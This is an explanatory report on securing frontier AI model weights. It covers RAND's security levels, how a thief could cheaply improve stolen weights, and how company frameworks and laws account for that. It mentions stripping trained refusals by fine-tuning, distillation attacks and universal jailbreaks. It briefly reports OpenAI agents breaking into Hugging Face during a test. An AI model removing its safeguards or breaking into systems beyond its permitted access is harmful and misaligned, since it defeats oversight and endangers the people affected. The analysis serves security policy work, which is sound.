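# Setting AI Security Levels by How Cheaply a Stolen Model Can Be Improved

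## What a thief gets from stolen weights, and two ways to decide how well to guard them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a file that can fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable computers can run the model.

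AI companies therefore guard their weights, and several have promised to strengthen that protection as their models become more dangerous. How much protection they need depends on whether they measure the danger by testing the model they have built or by asking what a thief could turn it into.

The second question arises because of the way companies make models. The first and largest training run builds general ability from enormous amounts of text, and it is expensive. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Everything after the first run is called post-training. In this stage developers train the model to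 follow instructions, work through problems and refuse requests they consider harmful. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that post-training techniques can bring major jumps in capability, "typically at a low cost". Leading companies now spend heavily on post-training too, so a further round can be cheap, but not every round is. Still, a thief avoids the expense of the first run and can cheaply redo the post-training as often as they like.

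Using the stolen file also costs little. RAND names only two prerequisites, the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture, which is the layout the numbers fit into, from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

### Why theft is worse than misuse

Most people use a model through a service that runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts and fix weaknesses once somebody finds them. A trick that gets a criminal past the model's refusals may stop working within days.

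None of this works on a stolen copy. Many safeguards sit in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* notes, so whoever holds the file could strip them out and pass an unrestricted version on to others. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry effort to protect AI data centers, makes the same point about safety training and adds that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The thief can also retrain the model unobserved, and no one else can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens the risks to those of models whose developers publish the weights, but considers them worse because closed models are on average more capable and a thief does not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies toward caution.

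It is hard to know how often this has happened. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day permanently leaked, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

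### Three ways to improve a model

A thief can improve a stolen model using the same methods as any legitimate customer, such as an online shop that wants a better help desk.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. The shop might train the model on a few thousand of its best past conversations so that the replies follow the shop's manner and policies. This changes the weights but takes little computing compared with the first training run.

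**Distillation** is training one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The shop could pay for a large model to write fifty thousand good answers and then train a small, cheap model to produce similar ones. Companies do this to each other on a much larger scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

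**Scaffolding** is software that gives a model tools, memory, plans or repeated attempts without changing its weights. The shop's version might look up orders in a database, use a calculator, and ask the model for a second draft when the first fails a check.

Distillation can help an attacker in two ways. RAND lists it among 38 methods of attack because an outsider can use it to imitate a model without access to the weights. A thief who already has the weights can also use it to improve the stolen model, by training it on the outputs of a newer model, perhaps one that anyone can rent.

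Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, scaffolding and careful prompting are cheap and straightforward. They write that small teams or even individuals could use these methods to improve publicly available models. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model, which may be more capable to begin with.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security mostly use the scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted break-in operations into five classes by the people, time, money and prior access behind them, with each class including the abilities of those below it. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of operation each should stop, and listed the minimum measures a company would need for each level. The table below gives the attacker descriptions as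 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, and its last column gives one of RAND's measures for each level.

| Level | Operation it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices |
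| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A network with no link to the outside world |

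SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND's wording is also weaker for SL5 than for SL3. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So a company that chooses SL4 is relying on contested judgment about what SL4 would stop.

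The classes also depend on the number of people attacking, so they may be out of date. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Breaking into a company falls far short of stealing its weights, but if AI does part of the labor, three people may be able to do what the table assigns to ten.

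RAND's security levels describe what it would probably take to stop a given attacker, but not which level each of a company's models should have. RAND states explicitly that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Someone still has to work out how to decide which level a model needs.

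### Current capability or potential

A company could use either of two rules for that step. Under the first, it protects a model according to its current capability, meaning what the model can already do in the developer's tests. If the result is below the capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, the existing protection is enough. Most company frameworks start from such tests, though some also account for possible improvements to the model.

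Under the second rule the company protects the model according to its potential: the highest capability that a given thief could reach with it, within a stated budget and time. Write this as P(a, t), the best result that attacker a can reach by time t after the theft. More fully,

P(a, t) = the maximum of C(m) over all m in M(a, t),

where M(a, t) is the set of versions of the model that attacker a can build by time t within the improvement budget, and C(m) is the score of version m on whatever test measures the danger. Each version is a combination of weights and surrounding software, so fine-tuning, distillation and scaffolding all count, alone or together.

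P(a, t) is never lower than the model's current capability, provided that the thief can run the model as well as the developer's testers did, because the definition includes the unaltered model among the versions. P(a, t) also never falls as t grows, because a stolen file does not wear out and the thief can always keep the best version so far.

The choice between the rules matters for models that score below a threshold but could be improved enough to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 70 points on a test of dangerous ability and a new model scores 55. If a thief with a modest budget could raise the score to 60 within a year, neither rule requires extra protection. If the same thief could raise it to 75, only the second rule requires a higher security level.

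The value of a is hard to specify because RAND's budgets cover only the break-in, not what happens afterwards. A gang that spends $1 million on getting the weights may have nothing left for improving them, or may sell the file to a buyer with a computing cluster. An employee who copies the file for free may post it online, and then the attacker that matters is the most capable of everybody who downloads it. The second rule also requires the developer to estimate the results of work that no one has yet done, which can't simply be read off a test, while the first rule is more convenient because its input already exists.

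### Why the choice comes before the theft

A company whose model weights are stolen can't limit the damage later the way victims of most security failures can, by changing passwords or canceling cards. If it guards a model at SL2 for a year, then learns of a cheap way to make the model far more dangerous and moves it to SL4, the new protection covers only the copies it still controls. Anyone who stole the weights during that year can use the new method too. A company that sets a model's protection by testing it at release is therefore betting that no improvement discovered while a stolen copy is still useful will make the model too dangerous for that protection.

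Strong protection is also slow to build. RAND warned that some measures at the top of its scale may take years. Sella Nevo, first-named author of RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for developing security alongside dangerous capabilities "rather than after it's too late". The essay also proposes pilot facilities that could double as emergency shelter for models found to need it after training. Such a shelter would help only if the need were discovered before the model was stolen.

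### How far protection has come

Public estimates put the leading companies around the middle of the scale. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, based on personal dealings with the companies, that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. On December 4, 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026) relays the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, along with the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

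Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about their precision, and two anonymous sources are limited evidence. But Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, as Faisal summarizes it, also supports the assessments. It lists sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together software flaws unknown to the vendor, as "out of scope" for current safeguards, and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. The exclusion of insiders matters because SL3 should stop them as well as criminals.

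SL5 is further off. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and the most detailed plan for reaching it is still a first draft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and staff vetting, all of which "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

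The design centers on a network with no outside connection. Inside it are even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only approved and signed code can run. Each enclave stays within a single building, and a physical cap on outgoing data is meant to hold even if every other defense fails. The cap relies on the size of the file, since one terabyte takes more than eleven days to transfer at one megabyte per second. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the cap may also make it infeasible for the owner to train one model across several sites, and they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips also fall short of what the draft requires, and chipmakers need years to add security features.

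The strictest controls in the draft apply to "covered models", meaning models that pass capability thresholds the company sets. The company also decides whether to judge a model as it stands or as it would be after a thief improved it.

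## How company frameworks and laws count improvement after a theft

In 2023, companies began to put in writing how they count improvements made to a model after it is stolen. The earliest wording was the most exact, and it has loosened since, mostly because the numbers were hard to defend. Legislators have largely left companies to choose how to count these improvements.

### Anthropic's 1% clause

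The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. A model belonged in ASL-3 if it met either condition immediately or after further post-training "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost".

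That rule is based on a model's potential and sets a budget for improving it. For GPT-4, at RAND's figure of $78 million, the thief's budget would be up to $780,000. Anthropic also said it would count the best techniques it knew of for elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), including fine-tuning, scaffolding and skilled prompting.

With theft in mind, Anthropic judged that anyone could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's trained refusals within the 1% limit. A model's level therefore depended on its underlying knowledge and ability, and refusals would not lower it. Security for an ASL-3 model had to be good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal it, and that a state could steal it only at significant expense.

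The clause covered only the methods known at the time of the test, and a thief can wait for better ones. Anthropic partly acknowledged this when it listed the dangers of a stolen ASL-3 model, which included a small risk that later advances in post-training would let the model survive and spread by itself.

Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, which might have covered some of that waiting, although the company meant it for something else. The company tracked growth in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with gains in the efficiency of methods. It promised to test models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The buffer meant that the tests should raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If that level is 600 units, the alarm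 should come at 100. A model tested at 99 units raises no alarm, and a fourfold rise triggers its next test at 396, still short of 600.

The buffer kept Anthropic from overshooting during its own training, but a thief could use it up by improving the stolen model. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives an informal estimate that post-training improvements amount to a factor of three a year. At that pace, a model stolen at 99 units would reach 600 in about 20 months, and one stolen at 396, just before the next test, would take less than five.

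### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

Anthropic removed both numbers in version 2.0, in October 2024. It explained that specific testing methods can go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say precisely how large a buffer should be. It had also struggled to follow its own rules. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of testing finished three days late, and Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

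These are decent reasons for giving up the buffer, which required a forecast, but weaker reasons for giving up the 1%. A company can spend a fixed sum on improving a model and see what it can do without forecasting anything, and it can update the methods without changing the sum. In the 2023 text, the 1% helped decide which models belonged in ASL-3, so dropping it changed the rule itself. The changelog describes the 1% as an amount of computing for elicitation, which makes it sound like a detail of test procedure.

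### "Widely accessible" improvements

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 14, 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy defined widely accessible methods as those that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they tested versions of the model without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider the scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

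Anthropic's later policy went further on timing than its 2023 policy by including headroom, a margin for later improvements, in case somebody stole the model in the months after testing and made it dangerous. Anthropic gave no figure for the margin and warned that such effects were very difficult to estimate. Testers also had to forecast informally how far scores might rise before the next full round of testing. That round was due once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure.

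The 1% clause counted improvements a thief could make with the best methods Anthropic knew, including any it kept secret. The new definition in version 2.2 left out methods that depend on confidential information, but an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to take the company's training methods.

The burden of proof made up for some of this vagueness. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It did this later that month with Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out the need for them. Under such a rule, uncertainty about what a thief could achieve leads to stronger protection, which it would not do under a rule that waits for a model to fail a test.

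Version 2.2 also required ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods, but not states that targeted Anthropic specifically. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to those states' ability to do harm. This is sensible in principle, since a model that greatly helps an amateur may do little for a government weapons program. But the further testing followed the same procedure, which used widely accessible improvements as its standard, and a state can go well beyond those.

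The insider exclusion is harder to defend. In its May 2025 revision, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal the weights. But a company can patch a jailbreak, whereas one employee who posts the weights online permanently gives large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument works only if such a leak is very unlikely.

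### Written arguments in place of fixed levels

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force from July 8, keeps the ASL names for existing protections but no longer defines future levels by lists of controls. Instead, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a strong argument that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, whether through its products or stolen weights.

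How strong the argument must be depends on what the model can do. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not gain much from it, which would probably require precautions against opportunistic theft. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. For these models, the developer must consider well-resourced groups. Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The developer should show that such groups are unlikely to cause catastrophe, even through "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It recommends the same for models that can automate the work of large research teams,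 where the developer must also consider groups backed by the most powerful states.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. For the novel-weapons threshold, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It also promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it clearly leads the field, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument. If all its competitors have strong safety arguments, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise to delay applies if competitors are close behind and careless.

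Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The first is that specific lists of future controls had proved too rigid. The second is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to build defenses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Version 2.2 already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without them. But the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

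Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy names modified weights as a danger but no longer sets an improvement budget, defines accessible methods or includes headroom for the months after a test. It also drops the requirement to retest after a fourfold rise or six months. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. A good report could cover how far a thief could improve a stolen model in more detail than the old rules required, but a report that ignored the question would not clearly break the policy.

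### OpenAI counts fine-tuning when it plans to release the weights

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A model with High capability needs security controls. At Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

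OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything an adversary could extract from the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolding available. Beyond that, they match their effort to the access OpenAI expects people to have, and the framework's example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Before OpenAI published the weights of a model in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous others could make it.

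A thief has the same access to the weights as someone who downloads a published model. If a company needs fine-tuning tests before releasing the weights, it also needs them when there is a real chance of theft, because how well it should guard a model depends on how much damage a theft would do. OpenAI could reply that theft deserves less testing effort because it is much less likely than a planned release, which is certain. That reasoning is sound for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't apply to deciding how well to guard one.

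OpenAI also assumes that if a model falls short of the High capability threshold, versions that OpenAI itself fine-tunes or distills from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but it gives less weight to how much a stolen model could be improved. OpenAI's product teams are not trying to make a model more dangerous, so their versions are weak evidence of what a determined thief could do.

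OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that methods improve. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do, accounts for this uncertainty and reassesses its tests as needed. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound, which a company can estimate by adding a safety buffer to its results; OpenAI mentions no buffer. The critique also quotes OpenAI's promise in the earlier framework to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, and says OpenAI ignored this part of the promise.

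OpenAI's security requirements are similarly open-ended. They include layered defenses, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, but do not name a RAND level or specify which attackers the controls should stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can judge a company's security from principles this general.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI responded with stronger protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments,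 tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

This was a partial pause, whereas the 2025 framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. But OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. The framework distinguishes between the two, though version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not. The announcement doesn't specify a security level or class of attacker, so it is impossible to tell how much harder the weights became to steal.

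On August 18 OpenAI followed up with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cites Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI has since released Astra and rated it Critical. The UK AI Security Institute judged that its own tests supported the rating (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). When OpenAI gave the rating, its security was reportedly still no higher than SL3.

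### Google DeepMind ties abilities to RAND levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states more clearly than other company policies which security level each model ability calls for. Version 3, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions, and matches them to security levels (SLs) on RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for those that could substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. The company addresses these recommendations to the whole field, because one developer's security achieves much less if others leave similar models exposed.

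SL2 is low for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because protection against crime syndicates starts at SL3 on RAND's scale. The framework notes that a thief may be able to remove the safeguards, which is a reason for stronger protection.

Google DeepMind accounts for how much a model could be improved mainly through its tests. It gives models scaffolding and other additions so that the results reflect systems other people are likely to build. It also runs early-warning evaluations meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, set testing intervals much like Anthropic's, with a test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions dropped the fixed schedule. They keep a safety buffer, which the company can adjust if progress speeds up,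 but do not specify how much money or time a thief might have.

### The European rules

GovAI says company frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws adopted the frameworks' general structure and left companies to set most of the difficult numbers.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders not backed by a state and insiders, and must consider its models' current and expected capabilities when doing so. Expected capabilities could include those a thief might add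 to a stolen model, but a company could also read the phrase as covering only the next model it plans to train.

The Code is firmer on testing. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computing, and must match what realistic misusers could manage. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. This margin is effectively headroom, though the Code lets each company decide its size. A company that applied both the testing rules and the security goal would come close to protecting models according to their potential, but the Code does not explicitly connect the two.

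A signatory is also exempt from applying the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense if thieves could improve the public model at least as much as the stolen one. If the stolen model is worse today but easier to improve, comparing the two models' current capabilities is the wrong test.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. The Commission wanted to spare ordinary businesses that fine-tune a model from the duties of a large developer. The threshold doesn't measure danger, though it is easy to mistake for an improvement budget. Someone who used 10% of the original computing to make a model better at cyberattacks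 would fall well below it, but would spend about ten times what Anthropic's 1% clause allowed for, if costs are proportional to computing.

### California and the federal draft

California came closest to passing a law that covers a thief's improvements when its legislature approved SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with their derivatives, including copies that someone else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning beyond that, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model with its own responsible developer. The original developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care over harms from versions that others had substantially improved.

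The bill also required developers to protect their models against unauthorized access and unsafe post-training modifications, including by advanced state-backed hackers, and to address the risk of such modifications in testing. Developers of open models objected strongly to being held responsible for what others did with their models. That objection has less force for stolen models, since a company has much more control over whether its weights leak than over what people do with weights it has published. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. His argument deserves some sympathy, since cheap improvements are one way for a smaller model to become dangerous.

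Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has no comparable rule about other people's derivatives. The threshold is still 10^26 operations, and the developer's own later fine-tuning counts toward it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material changes. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company that promises in its framework to count a thief's improvements must do so until it changes the framework, but the law doesn't require a company to explain why it made no such promise.

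SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then, a thief may have had a year or more to improve the model.

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued only voluntary draft guidance. Its AI 800-1, first published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025, makes managing the risk of model theft a separate objective. It advises developers to assess who might steal a model and to go ahead with development only if they can manage the resulting risk of misuse. But NIST doesn't specify an improvement budget or margin, so two developers could both follow the draft and reach quite different security levels for the same model.

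The table compares the documents. "None stated" means the document gives no rule on the point, although a company may still consider it in practice.

| Document | What triggers protection | Thief assumed | Improvement budget | Headroom | Security required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Dangerous ability, now or after cheap post-training | Non-state attackers; states face significant expense | Under 1% of training cost | Sixfold buffer, meant for growth in training | ASL-3 |
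| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Failure to show that a model is well below a threshold | Mainly non-state attackers at ASL-3 | Methods open to a moderately resourced group | For the months after testing; no figure | ASL-3, with ASL-4 for higher thresholds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Weapons or automated-research abilities | From individuals to groups backed by top states, depending on the ability | None stated | None stated | At least ASL-3 for weapons abilities; about SL4 recommended industry-wide for the higher thresholds |
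| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical ability | Unspecified insiders and outsiders | Best scaffolding; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | None stated; results count as a lower bound | High controls; at Critical, a halt until a standard exists |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Critical capability levels | The attacker for the matching RAND level | Scaffolding and other additions; no sum | Early-warning alarms; no fixed size | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |
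| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | Named by the company; must include insiders and non-state outsiders | Whatever realistic misusers could manage | Safety margin; no fixed size | The company's own security goal |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Includes advanced state-backed hackers | Fine-tuning below 3 × 10^25 operations | None stated | Reasonable protection |
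| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; framework duty above $500 million in revenue | Insiders and outsiders | None stated | None stated | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Risk of misuse after theft | Identified by the developer | None stated | None stated | Enough to manage the risk |

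## Choosing the thief and the improvement budget

A company that wants to set a model's security by how capable a thief could make it must first decide which kind of thief it is guarding against and how much that thief can spend on improving the model. Whether an improvement is cheap depends on that budget. Renting a thousand AI chips for two weeks costs about $1 million, which is far more than a lone hacker can afford but trivial for a large intelligence agency.

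### Percentages, sums and methods

The company could set the budget as a share of the model's training cost, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its 1% clause. At 1%, the thief's budget would be $100,000 for a training run that cost $10 million and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion, a hundredfold increase only because the company spent more. Real training costs have also risen. RAND's figure for GPT-4 gives a budget of $780,000. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million, which gives a budget of $5 million.

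Setting the thief's budget as a percentage of the model's training cost makes some sense, because each step of further training costs more on a larger model. A budget of 1% therefore pays for roughly the same proportion of extra training whatever the model's size. But the budget can also shrink when it shouldn't, as training becomes more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company could match a $100 million model a year later for about $35 million. The thief's assumed budget would fall from $1 million to $350,000, although the new model would be just as dangerous.

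The improvement budget also depends on which cost the percentage is applied to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for the first training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 1% of that is $2 million. But it estimates OpenAI's total research computing costs, including experiments and final runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. One percent of that total is $50 million for 2024 and $90 million for 2025.

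A fixed sum avoids these problems, but what it buys changes over time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour for one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. At that price, $1 million rents about 365,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 15 days. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it rents about 283,000 chip-hours.

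Computing has recently become more expensive to rent, although people usually expect it to get cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so the same money rented 28% fewer hours. Better methods may have made up the difference. If the computing needed for a given result was still halving every eight months, it fell by about 35% over those five months, and $1 million bought slightly more improvement in March than in October. This is a rough guess, because the halving estimate ends in 2023 and concerns training whole models rather than fine-tuning them. A company that uses a fixed sum should recalculate each year how much improvement it buys.

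The third option is to count whatever methods are widely accessible, as Anthropic did in 2025. This standard keeps up with published research without anyone revising a number, but it doesn't specify how much computing the thief can buy. A widely known method may achieve little with $1,000 of computing and a great deal with $1 million. It is also hard to say which methods a thief lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief can learn some of the techniques behind a model from its stolen weights. Their experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly steal a company's methods in several ways, such as by using exposed passwords or approaching former employees.

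The most useful improvement budget is a sum of money with a date attached, set separately for each kind of thief and accompanied by a current list of improvement methods.

### Matching the budget to the attacker

We start with RAND's break-in budgets and assume that each attacker can spend the same amount again on improving the model. The table below converts that second amount into H100 time at $2.74 an hour.

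| Level meant to stop the attacker | Break-in budget | What an equal sum would rent |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | $1,000 | One chip for 15 days |
| SL2 | $10,000 | One chip for five months |
| SL3 | $1 million | 1,000 chips for 15 days |
| SL4 | $10 million | 1,000 chips for five months |
| SL5 | $1 billion | More than 40,000 chips for a year |

For states, the SL4 figure is much too low because it covers a single operation. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred of these a year, which implies resources of around $1 billion. RAND also cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020. States pay less for each extra attack than outsiders tend to estimate, because they can reuse tools they already have. Similarly, a state that already has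 a computing cluster and AI researchers can improve a stolen model for less.

Thieves who can defeat strong security can usually also pay for more improvement to the stolen model. Insiders are the main exception. RAND groups employees with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, but an employee has far less money than a syndicate. This smaller budget limits the improvement only if the employee keeps the model rather than passing it to someone with more money.

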